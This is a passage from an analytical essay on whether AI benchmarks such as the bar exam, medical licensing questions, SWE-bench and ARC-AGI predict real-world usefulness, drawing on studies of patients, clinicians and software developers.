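The first two rows come from the Illinois charts. For the other two, Martínez estimated the average and spread of first-time scores and assumed that they follow a normal distribution. The final step is easy to check. Of every 100 first-time candidates, about 31 score below 270 and fail, and about 62 score below GPT-4. That leaves 31 people who passed with a lower score than GPT-4, out of 69 who passed:

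```
(62 − 31) / (100 − 31)  =  31/69  ≈  45%
```

The article's abstract gives the 48th percentile for this group, which is the value in Martínez's table for a slightly higher score of 300.

Martínez said the fairest comparison is with first-time candidates or, if the percentile is meant to compare GPT-4 with lawyers, with those who passed (Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*). The original researchers rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His choice of groups seems right for a claim about lawyers, but even the last row doesn't rank GPT-4 among lawyers by ability. As Martínez acknowledges, candidates gain little professionally from scoring above the pass mark, so many probably stop studying once they expect to pass.

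The written score is uncertain for another reason. Official graders are trained, follow a detailed marking guide for each question and practise on a shared set of essays until their marks agree. Katz and his colleagues instead compared GPT-4's answers with good answers published by the state of Maryland, and only the state's exam board knows the exact marks those received. They knew at first which answers were GPT-4's, but independent lawyers who later marked blinded samples gave equal or higher scores. Martínez calculates that if the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time candidates to the 24th.

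When Martínez repeated the test of GPT-4 on the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, it answered 75.6% correctly, compared with 75.7% in the original test. But the score varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given worked examples and a tailored prompt. Among people who passed the exam, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

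GPT-4 still passed despite these corrections, since its total would have to be 28 points too high for it to have failed in most states. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the improvement was very large whichever group of candidates is used for comparison. The corrections mainly affect headlines such as Forbes's, which said that GPT-4 "beats 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar".

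### What lawyers do besides answering exam questions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, thought the percentile was an answer to the wrong question. They gave two reasons in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in AI Snake Oil, the first of which was contamination. They extended Horace He's check of GPT-4 on Codeforces problems and found that it regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September 2021 but none from after 12 September, close to the end of its training data. They suspected that similar leaks had raised its scores on other exams. This objection is weaker for the bar exam, and they noted that OpenAI's collaborators seemed to have run a fresh test.

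Their second reason would apply even if every question were new. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so a model that has read thousands of them can answer another with fairly shallow reasoning. A person usually has to reason more deeply to get the same mark, and can use that ability later with clients. A model has much less to draw on when it faces a new court ruling or a technology that no court has considered. Narayanan and Kapoor added that professional exams stress subject knowledge over practical skills, and so overemphasise "precisely the thing that language models are good at".

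Martínez's figures partly support this. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was at the 69th percentile on multiple choice but only the 15th on the written half, which he considers closer to what lawyers do. The second figure is rough because of the doubts about the marking. He also cites a study by Blair-Stanek and colleagues in which GPT-4 did worse than the average student on law school exams.

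Narayanan and Kapoor went too far in saying that we can learn "very little" from the exam results about how a model would handle professional work. A model that failed the bar exam badly, as GPT-3.5 did, would be a poor choice for legal research. A model's knowledge of the law is also useful to a lawyer, however the model acquired it. Martínez observes that GPT-4 in effect takes a closed-book exam with the book open, because it was trained on so much text. That makes the comparison with human candidates unfair, but practising lawyers can also look things up when they work.

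Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using AI tools in their jobs, which takes more effort than running an exam. A later review of AI in law by Kapoor and other researchers found that the capabilities with the most impact in legal work are the hardest to measure, as summarised by Reiter (2025) in *benchmarks distract us from what matters*. Newer models would presumably beat GPT-4's essay score, but a better mark on the same exam would not make those capabilities easier to measure.

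### Medical knowledge in the hands of the public

In medicine, researchers have gone further in testing what happens after a model passes the exam. The passing score on medical licensing exam questions is around 60%. In 2023 it was still news that ChatGPT could pass such an exam. Microsoft and OpenAI soon tested GPT-4 on questions behind a paywall, which the model was less likely to have memorised. By 2025 the best scores were nearly perfect, according to *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues published in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

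Bean and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps ordinary people decide what to do about a symptom. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. The options were self-care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden and very severe headache at the cinema.

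The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each talked to a different language model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which can search the internet. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, giving 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. An answer counted as identifying a relevant condition if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list.

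The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did about as well as the control group at choosing the level of care but significantly worse at naming conditions. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant one. If people with a chatbot did so about a third of the time, the control group did so roughly 47% of the time.

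On their own, the models nearly always named a relevant condition but chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average. They were much better at identifying what might be wrong than at assessing how urgently someone needed help, so users were not the only reason for poor advice on where to go.

### Where the conversations failed

For naming conditions, most of the loss happened between the model and the person. Averaged over the three models, the rate fell from 94.9% when a model saw the whole scenario to 68.6% when it had to rely on a participant's description. It roughly halved again between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Taking 34.5% as the final rate, the steps multiply like this:

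```
knowledge  ×  kept in conversation  ×  kept in final answer  =  result
  0.949    ×         0.723          ×         0.503          ≈  0.345
```

If the other two factors stayed the same, a model with perfect knowledge would raise the result only to about 36%, and a model that drew out everything it needed from the user would raise it to about 48%. If users had carried every correct suggestion into their answers, the result would have been 69%. These figures are rough because some participants may have thought of the condition themselves, and a model working alone may have scored higher partly by listing more possibilities than participants, who named only 1.33 conditions on average. Neither complication affects the comparison with the control group.

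To see what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and only 7 of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario was gallstones, didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

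Two participants described the same severe headache to GPT-4o in similar terms, each mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The correct diagnosis was a bleed around the brain. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had said that the headache came on suddenly. Bean and colleagues rightly treat this as an example of inconsistency, but a doctor would also have asked the second participant how the headache began. Patients often don't know which facts matter, so doctors learn to interview them. Whoever writes an exam question has already picked out the relevant facts for the candidate.

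The second loss, from conversation to final answer, is also partly due to the models. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better at picking out the right suggestion than chance. One participant trusted a model because it "seemed pretty confident". People without medical training could not easily have done much better with a list of correct and incorrect suggestions and no clear reason to prefer one.

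Professionals can have trouble using good advice too. Bean and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors with a language model were only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and another in which AI assistance did not improve radiologists' reading of chest X-rays. In both, the AI system alone did better than the doctors using it.

### Whether other tests gave any warning

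The researchers checked whether licensing-exam questions would have predicted these results. They gave the same models 236 questions that mentioned the conditions in the scenarios. The models usually passed, but their scores had little relation to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the participants who used it for the matching scenario gave the right answer.

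Simulated patients were not a much better test. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations and told it to use plain language and act as if it had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

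On scenarios where simulated patients scored ten points higher, people scored two to three points higher on the level of care, depending on the model, and the same or slightly lower on naming conditions. If the simulation had predicted people's results well, both differences would have been about ten points. With only ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise and a weak relationship could exist, but a developer could not have relied on the simulation to find out that people would struggle.

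*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with 8 human experts and 14 medical trainees in simulated psychiatric consultations. On measures of clinical competence, the trainees beat the strongest model built for medicine by an average of 27 percentage points, and the experts beat it by 37. Experts were rated higher for interviewing, at 4.25 compared with 3.72 for the best models. The best models did better on expressed empathy, at 2.16 compared with 1.22 for the experts, and on the appropriateness of treatment. The experts' lead in interviewing fits what Bean and colleagues saw, but the consultations were simulated, and real patients might respond differently to either group.

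The study by Bean and colleagues has limits. The participants were acting out a scenario for a small payment and were not ill or frightened. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Finding out would require another study with real people.

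### The same model as a check on clinicians

Two studies in Kenya also used GPT-4o, but to check clinicians' notes. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into the officers' note-taking software. Each time an officer finishes a section, such as the patient's history or the diagnosis, the tool sends the notes to GPT-4o and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must read a red warning before continuing but can then ignore it.

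This design avoids much of what went wrong in the British study. A trained person examines the patient and writes down what matters, the model checks the record without being asked, and someone who understands the advice decides whether to follow it. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she had heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest. The model could not have heard the sound itself, but she credited it with helping her catch a possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed the defect.

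*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without an AI decision support tool. Penda randomly chose which officers in each clinic got the tool. A panel of 108 doctors reviewed notes from 5,666 of the visits without knowing which group they came from. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits with the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 35% without it.

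OpenAI funded this study, and several of its employees co-wrote it. The reviewers judged written notes, so they could have mistaken a better note for better care. Two doctors reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether there had been an error, although this would be more likely to hide a difference between the groups than to create one. Patients' own reports were less clear. About a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

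The tool had a larger effect on errors only after Penda changed how officers used it. In the first month, they often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by 4.3%, which was not statistically significant. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues explain it, and showed officers how often they ignored its warnings. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning dropped from 35–40% to 20%, and the reduction in treatment errors rose to 12.7%. The model was GPT-4o throughout, so its exam score could not explain the improvement.

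A second study measured whether patients got better. In 2025, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues ran a randomised trial of the tool with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The main outcome was whether treatment had failed within 14 days, as judged by experts. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

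Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the researchers estimated about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The results make a large effect on short-term recovery unlikely, but most patients in primary care get better anyway, which leaves little room for any tool to improve recovery. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

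Expert reviewers did find better work in the AI group's notes. The odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times those in the control group, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost about 4 cents. These results also count against concluding from the British study alone that GPT-4o's medical knowledge was useless in practice.

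The trial also recorded whether officers followed the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the outputs that came with red warnings and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%, and the experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Unlike the earlier study, the trial offered officers no extra incentives to use the tool. It therefore measured both GPT-4o's knowledge and the officers' willingness to act on it, while a licensing exam tests only knowledge.

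## SWE-bench: passing the tests and writing code that maintainers accept

Researchers had to run trials in clinics to find out whether GPT-4o's medical knowledge helped patients. Software projects leave much better records. Many keep their code on GitHub, a public website, along with old bug reports and the changes that fixed them. SWE-bench turns these records into a test, so its tasks resemble an engineer's work far more than interview questions do. But a computer still marks the answers, and the project's maintainers might not accept code that passes. Even if they do, the code may not have saved anyone time, and any time saved may not lead to more finished software.

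### From a bug report to a score

Jimenez and his co-authors started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, as Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, describe. They kept those that the project had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that also changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after each change, and dropped it unless at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, which work as follows:

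1. The tester restores the project's repository, meaning all its code and files, to its state before the fix.
2. The model receives the repository and the text of the issue, usually a bug report or a request for a feature.
3. The model writes a patch, which lists the lines of code to remove and add.
4. The tester applies the patch and runs unit tests that the model has not seen. Some of them failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch solves the problem. The rest passed both before and after, so they check that the patch hasn't broken something else.
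5. The patch counts as a success only if it passes every test.

The average repository has 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes about 33 of them. In one task, a user had reported that Sphinx, a program that produces documentation, formatted one kind of heading wrongly when a certain setting was on. A model found the right function but rewrote it as if the setting were always on. The hidden tests also ran Sphinx with the setting off, which exposed the mistake.

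The best model in 2023, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It could not browse the repository and saw only the files that a simple text search returned. In about 65% of tasks, the search missed every file that the human fix had changed. When the researchers gave Claude 2 the right files, it solved 4.8%.

Jimenez and colleagues described progress on SWE-bench as a step towards models that are "more practical, intelligent, and autonomous". They also warned that tests alone can't guarantee good code, since models often wrote code that was less thorough or less readable than a person's.

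### What the Verified subset fixed

Some of the original tasks were close to impossible. In one, a user complained that the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the maintainers had settled on in a discussion the model could not see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three people checking each. It discarded a task if any of the three found a serious problem, which eliminated 68.3%. The most common complaint was that the tests might reject a valid solution. OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench chose 500 of the remaining tasks.

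GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. The new set was easier, with 196 problems that a developer could fix in under 15 minutes and only 45 that would take more than an hour. But scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, so removing unfair tasks probably accounted for some of the increase.

| Date | Systems | Benchmark | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|
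| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | Leading agents | Original | 20% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| Early 2025 | Leading models | Verified | 40–52% |
| August 2025 | Leading models | Verified | 74.9% |
| February 2026 | Leading models | Verified | 80.9% |

Better harnesses account for part of this rise. On an easier subset of the original benchmark, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software around it. The improvement is just as real for someone who uses the whole system, but we can't tell from the scores how much of it came from the model.

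### Faulty tests and remembered fixes

By February 2026 progress on Verified had slowed, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the remaining problems were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the 138.

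That figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked out the problems that a strong model kept failing. It corresponds to 82 problems out of 500:

```
faulty share of the benchmark           =  82/500      =  16.4%
highest score if nobody could pass them =  100 − 16.4  =  83.6%
```

The leading score of 80.9% was within three points of this limit, so Verified was nearly saturated even though models seemed to be failing almost a fifth of it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark, gives an earlier error estimate of 5–10% and now labels it "Flawed".

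In about 36% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the human fix that didn't matter. One hidden test calls a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 19%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One problem describes a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but its tests come from a pull request that fixed three.

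A model can pass tests like these if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needed a new parameter called "edit_only" that the description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the leading score had gained in the previous six months.

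OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, trying different approaches over 15 turns. Each of the three reproduced the original fix, or distinctive details of it, for at least some problems. Gemini did this for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores. Its claim that further gains no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work therefore goes beyond the evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* also pointed out that OpenAI might have a strategic interest in discrediting a test on which its rivals did well. But the faulty tests are public, so anyone can check them.

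OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. The benchmark's public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Within eight months, the leading score on these tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

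An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents examined these under a researcher's supervision, which led to a count of 200 broken tasks. A separate group of engineers counted 249. The other 445 tasks did not get this closer review, so some may be broken too.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. The leading score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but only 531 tasks remain after removing the 200 broken ones, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 of those. On the engineers' count of broken tasks, it must have passed at least 105. Memory or a lucky guess could explain some of these passes. Others may have been incomplete solutions that the tests failed to catch. The engineers considered this kind of gap in the tests the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

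Faulty tests can therefore push a score up or down. Let T be the share of a model's patches that are really correct, r the share of correct patches that the tests reject, and a the share of incorrect patches that they accept:

```
score = T × (1 − r) + (1 − T) × a
```

Suppose the tests reject 20% of correct patches (r) and accept 10% of incorrect ones (a). A model that is right 60% of the time then scores 52%, and one that is right 20% of the time scores 24%, so the gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 28. The tests will reject fewer correct patches from a model that has seen the original fixes, so it can outscore an equally good model that hasn't.

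### What maintainers thought of the patches

Even fair tests check only the behavior they were written to check. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with a closer reading of the code. Its 18 tasks came from two large open-source projects and had each taken maintainers 20 minutes to four hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of its runs, excluding those in which it had found the human solution on GitHub.

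METR's staff then read 15 of the patches, four of which had passed the tests. None could be merged without changes. Only one of the four that passed had a fault in its main function, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. Large projects with hundreds of contributors are strict about such things, and many smaller ones would care less.

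Four patches are too few to estimate how often passing code is fit to merge. Even if half of all passing patches were good enough, a sample of four would include none of them about 6% of the time. The reviewers also were not maintainers of these projects.

METR addressed both problems in a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), which covers 296 AI-written patches for 95 Verified problems. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed the patches without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although the projects had merged them all years earlier.

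METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68. Averaged over the five models, its figures work out roughly like this:

```
patches that pass the tests              ≈  56%
patches that maintainers would merge     ≈  21%
the same, relative to human patches      ≈  21/0.68  ≈  31%
```

The gap between the first and last of these was 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed, even after allowing for how strict they are with human code. They rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem.

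The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets feedback and revises the patch. Many of the rejected patches might have been acceptable after one round of feedback, and METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the figures may be out of date. METR found weak evidence that the acceptance rate was rising more slowly than test scores, but this evidence disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best available in their time.

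The maintainers in METR's study also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem, fewer than OpenAI's audit would suggest. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since 27 problems is a small sample. METR also counted a patch as wrongly rejected only if a maintainer would have merged it, and maintainers turned down a third of the human fixes. A patch that solved the problem but failed an unfair test would therefore not count if it was too untidy to merge.

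### Training on software repairs

Sutskever cited no experiment for his view that drilling a model on contest problems does little to improve its other work. Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim about software repairs in *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, an ICML position paper.

They took seven publicly available models that other groups had trained on records of agents resolving issues like those in SWE-bench. They compared each with the model it was built from, using three new tasks based on Django, which supplies 46% of the problems in Verified. A model had to write the body of a method (a named piece of a program) from its description, finish a half-written method, or find and repair a broken one. The fourth comparison used LiveCodeBench's contest problems. The table shows how many points each model gained or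 lost:

| Trained model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Finish | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
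| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

Every model improved greatly on Verified, but on the other tasks 18 of the 28 scores fell and 10 rose. Two of the models, OpenHands LM 32B and SWE-agent-LM-7B, sometimes ignored instructions on how to answer, which helps explain their worst results.

Shibaev and colleagues interpret this as a near-universal failure to transfer. The results for writing methods look a little better than that, because six of the seven models improved. Most of those gains are between two and five points, and with 359 test problems and one run per model, any single gain could be noise. But gains in six of seven models may reflect some real benefit.

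The training may also have taught skills that the Django tasks did not use. SWE-bench agents search through files, run programs and correct their own mistakes. The Django tests gave the models no tools, so getting better at this kind of work would have had little effect on their scores.

In a second experiment, Shibaev and colleagues trained two models on each Django task separately. All six resulting models improved on the task they were trained on. On tasks they were not trained on, 13 scores fell and five rose.

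These were fairly small open models with narrow extra training, so the results don't directly apply to the leading systems, whose developers train them on a much wider range of work. Shibaev and colleagues accept that stronger models tend to do better on most coding tasks. Leading models have also improved at reproducing pull requests from OpenAI's private code, which suggests that their progress wasn't limited to public problems. The study is most useful as a warning to anyone choosing between two similar models when one was trained specifically for the benchmark.

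### Time saved on real work

A patch that maintainers accept saves time only if instructing the agent, reading its code and correcting it takes less time than writing the code by hand. METR's reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each of the 15 patches from 2025 fit to merge, or 26 minutes for those that had passed the tests. The maintainers had needed about 78 minutes to do a task from scratch. A developer who started from the agent's patch would therefore have about 36 minutes on average for everything else before losing time. But the reviewers had the human solution in front of them, whereas a developer would first have to find out what was wrong with the patch.

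METR had already measured the effect on time directly in a trial on the same kind of work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks before the researchers randomly assigned each one, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

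The outcome was the percentage change in time:

```
S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1
```

The developers took 19% longer with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted savings of nearly 40%.

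Leading models could already solve 40–52% of Verified problems at the time. In an earlier trial at Google, described in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) estimated that 96 engineers finished a set task about 21% faster with AI, although the margin of error was wide. The two results can both be right, because everyone in Google's trial did the same assigned task, while METR's developers were changing large projects they knew extremely well, with high standards for new code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. They said that later models might well speed up the same developers.

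The developers' mistaken belief may be the more lasting finding. They had just spent months doing the same kind of work with and without AI and were wrong even about the direction of the effect, so surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them are weak evidence.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

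METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers were no longer willing to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20.

Suppose, for example, that AI halves the time for half of a set of equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%, but if developers withhold half of the tasks on which AI helps, the trial will measure a saving of only 17%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. METR believes developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but says its data are very weak evidence of how much faster.

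### From more code to more software

Other researchers have measured how much code developers produce, which is easier than measuring how long it takes them. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

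Output nearly doubled, but not until the tenth month. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. By this estimate, output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with practice. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase, and the additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

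Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The company was also an unusually favourable setting because it paid for AI tools without usage limits, and He and colleagues suggest treating the results as an upper bound. The gain was mostly in newer repositories, with little in old ones, which fits the slowdown METR had found in large, mature projects. Still, the gain would be surprising if SWE-bench scores were meaningless. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

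Code review became the bottleneck. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers soon checked more of them than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. A merged pull request in 2026 may therefore have had less scrutiny than one in 2024, which matters when merged pull requests are also the target. The share of changes that the company later reversed and the number of follow-up fixes both stayed flat. This is somewhat reassuring about quality, but design problems can take longer than a few months to appear.

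Pull requests are still an intermediate product, and He and colleagues call them only a proxy for productivity. Before a release, people also have to decide what to build and check that it works, and faster coding does little to speed up those steps.

Suppose a release takes ten weeks, and four of those are spent writing code. If AI doubles the speed of coding and nothing else changes, the release takes eight weeks, so the team can put out only 25% more releases in a year. Extra time spent on review would reduce that gain, and more releases would not help if nobody wants to use the program.

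## ARC-AGI: a test designed to measure learning of new tasks

Training on tasks similar to those in SWE-bench made the models that Shibaev and colleagues studied much better at SWE-bench, but mostly not at other programming. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, had argued years earlier that training can raise a score for any particular skill without a matching gain in general ability, and he built a test meant to avoid this. The test is now called ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence. It is in its third version, and AI systems have reached high scores on all three.

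### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet (2019) wrote in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that developers can "buy" any level of skill for a system by building in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did with chess, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Skill gained in either way shows little about how the system would cope with a different task.

Being good at chess shows intelligence in a person. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would have worked on other subjects too. This is why the coding-interview argument needs to defend premise 3, the claim that whatever makes a test a good predictor in people also holds for a machine. Chollet concluded that skill at a task can't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

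He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out several weights, his formal definition works roughly like this, averaged over all the tasks in some chosen range:

```
efficiency on a task  ≈  how far the task differs from what the system has prepared for
                         --------------------------------------------------------------
                                     built-in knowledge + experience
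```

If Sutskever's two students began with the same knowledge and reached the same standard, the one who practised for 100 hours would be far more intelligent by this measure than the one who practised for 10,000.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a large language model, whose training data is mostly secret. Chollet designed his test to hold them constant instead. Its puzzles require only knowledge that nearly everyone has from early childhood, such as counting, symmetry and the fact that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule and comes with only a few examples.

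The examples are pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In the first example of a simple made-up puzzle with five-row grids, a blue cell moves from the top row to the bottom. The rule might be to move it down four rows, or to turn the grid upside down. In the second example, a red cell moves from the middle row to the bottom, which rules out both. In the third, a green cell starts at the top of a column with a grey cell at the bottom, and ends up just above the grey one. So the rule is that cells fall until they reach the bottom row or another cell. The test grid has a yellow cell in the top row and a blue one in the middle of the same column, so the answer has blue in the bottom row and yellow directly above it.

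Not everyone accepts that ARC-AGI measures intelligence in general. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) supports Chollet's definition of intelligence but questions whether it captures everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmark may only measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

### The first version and o3

Two people who tried the private tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI scored 97% and 98%. The winner of a public contest in 2020 scored about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2020 entries together solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly with variations on this brute-force method. Nearly half of the test therefore did not require the ability to learn new tasks, which it was meant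 to measure.

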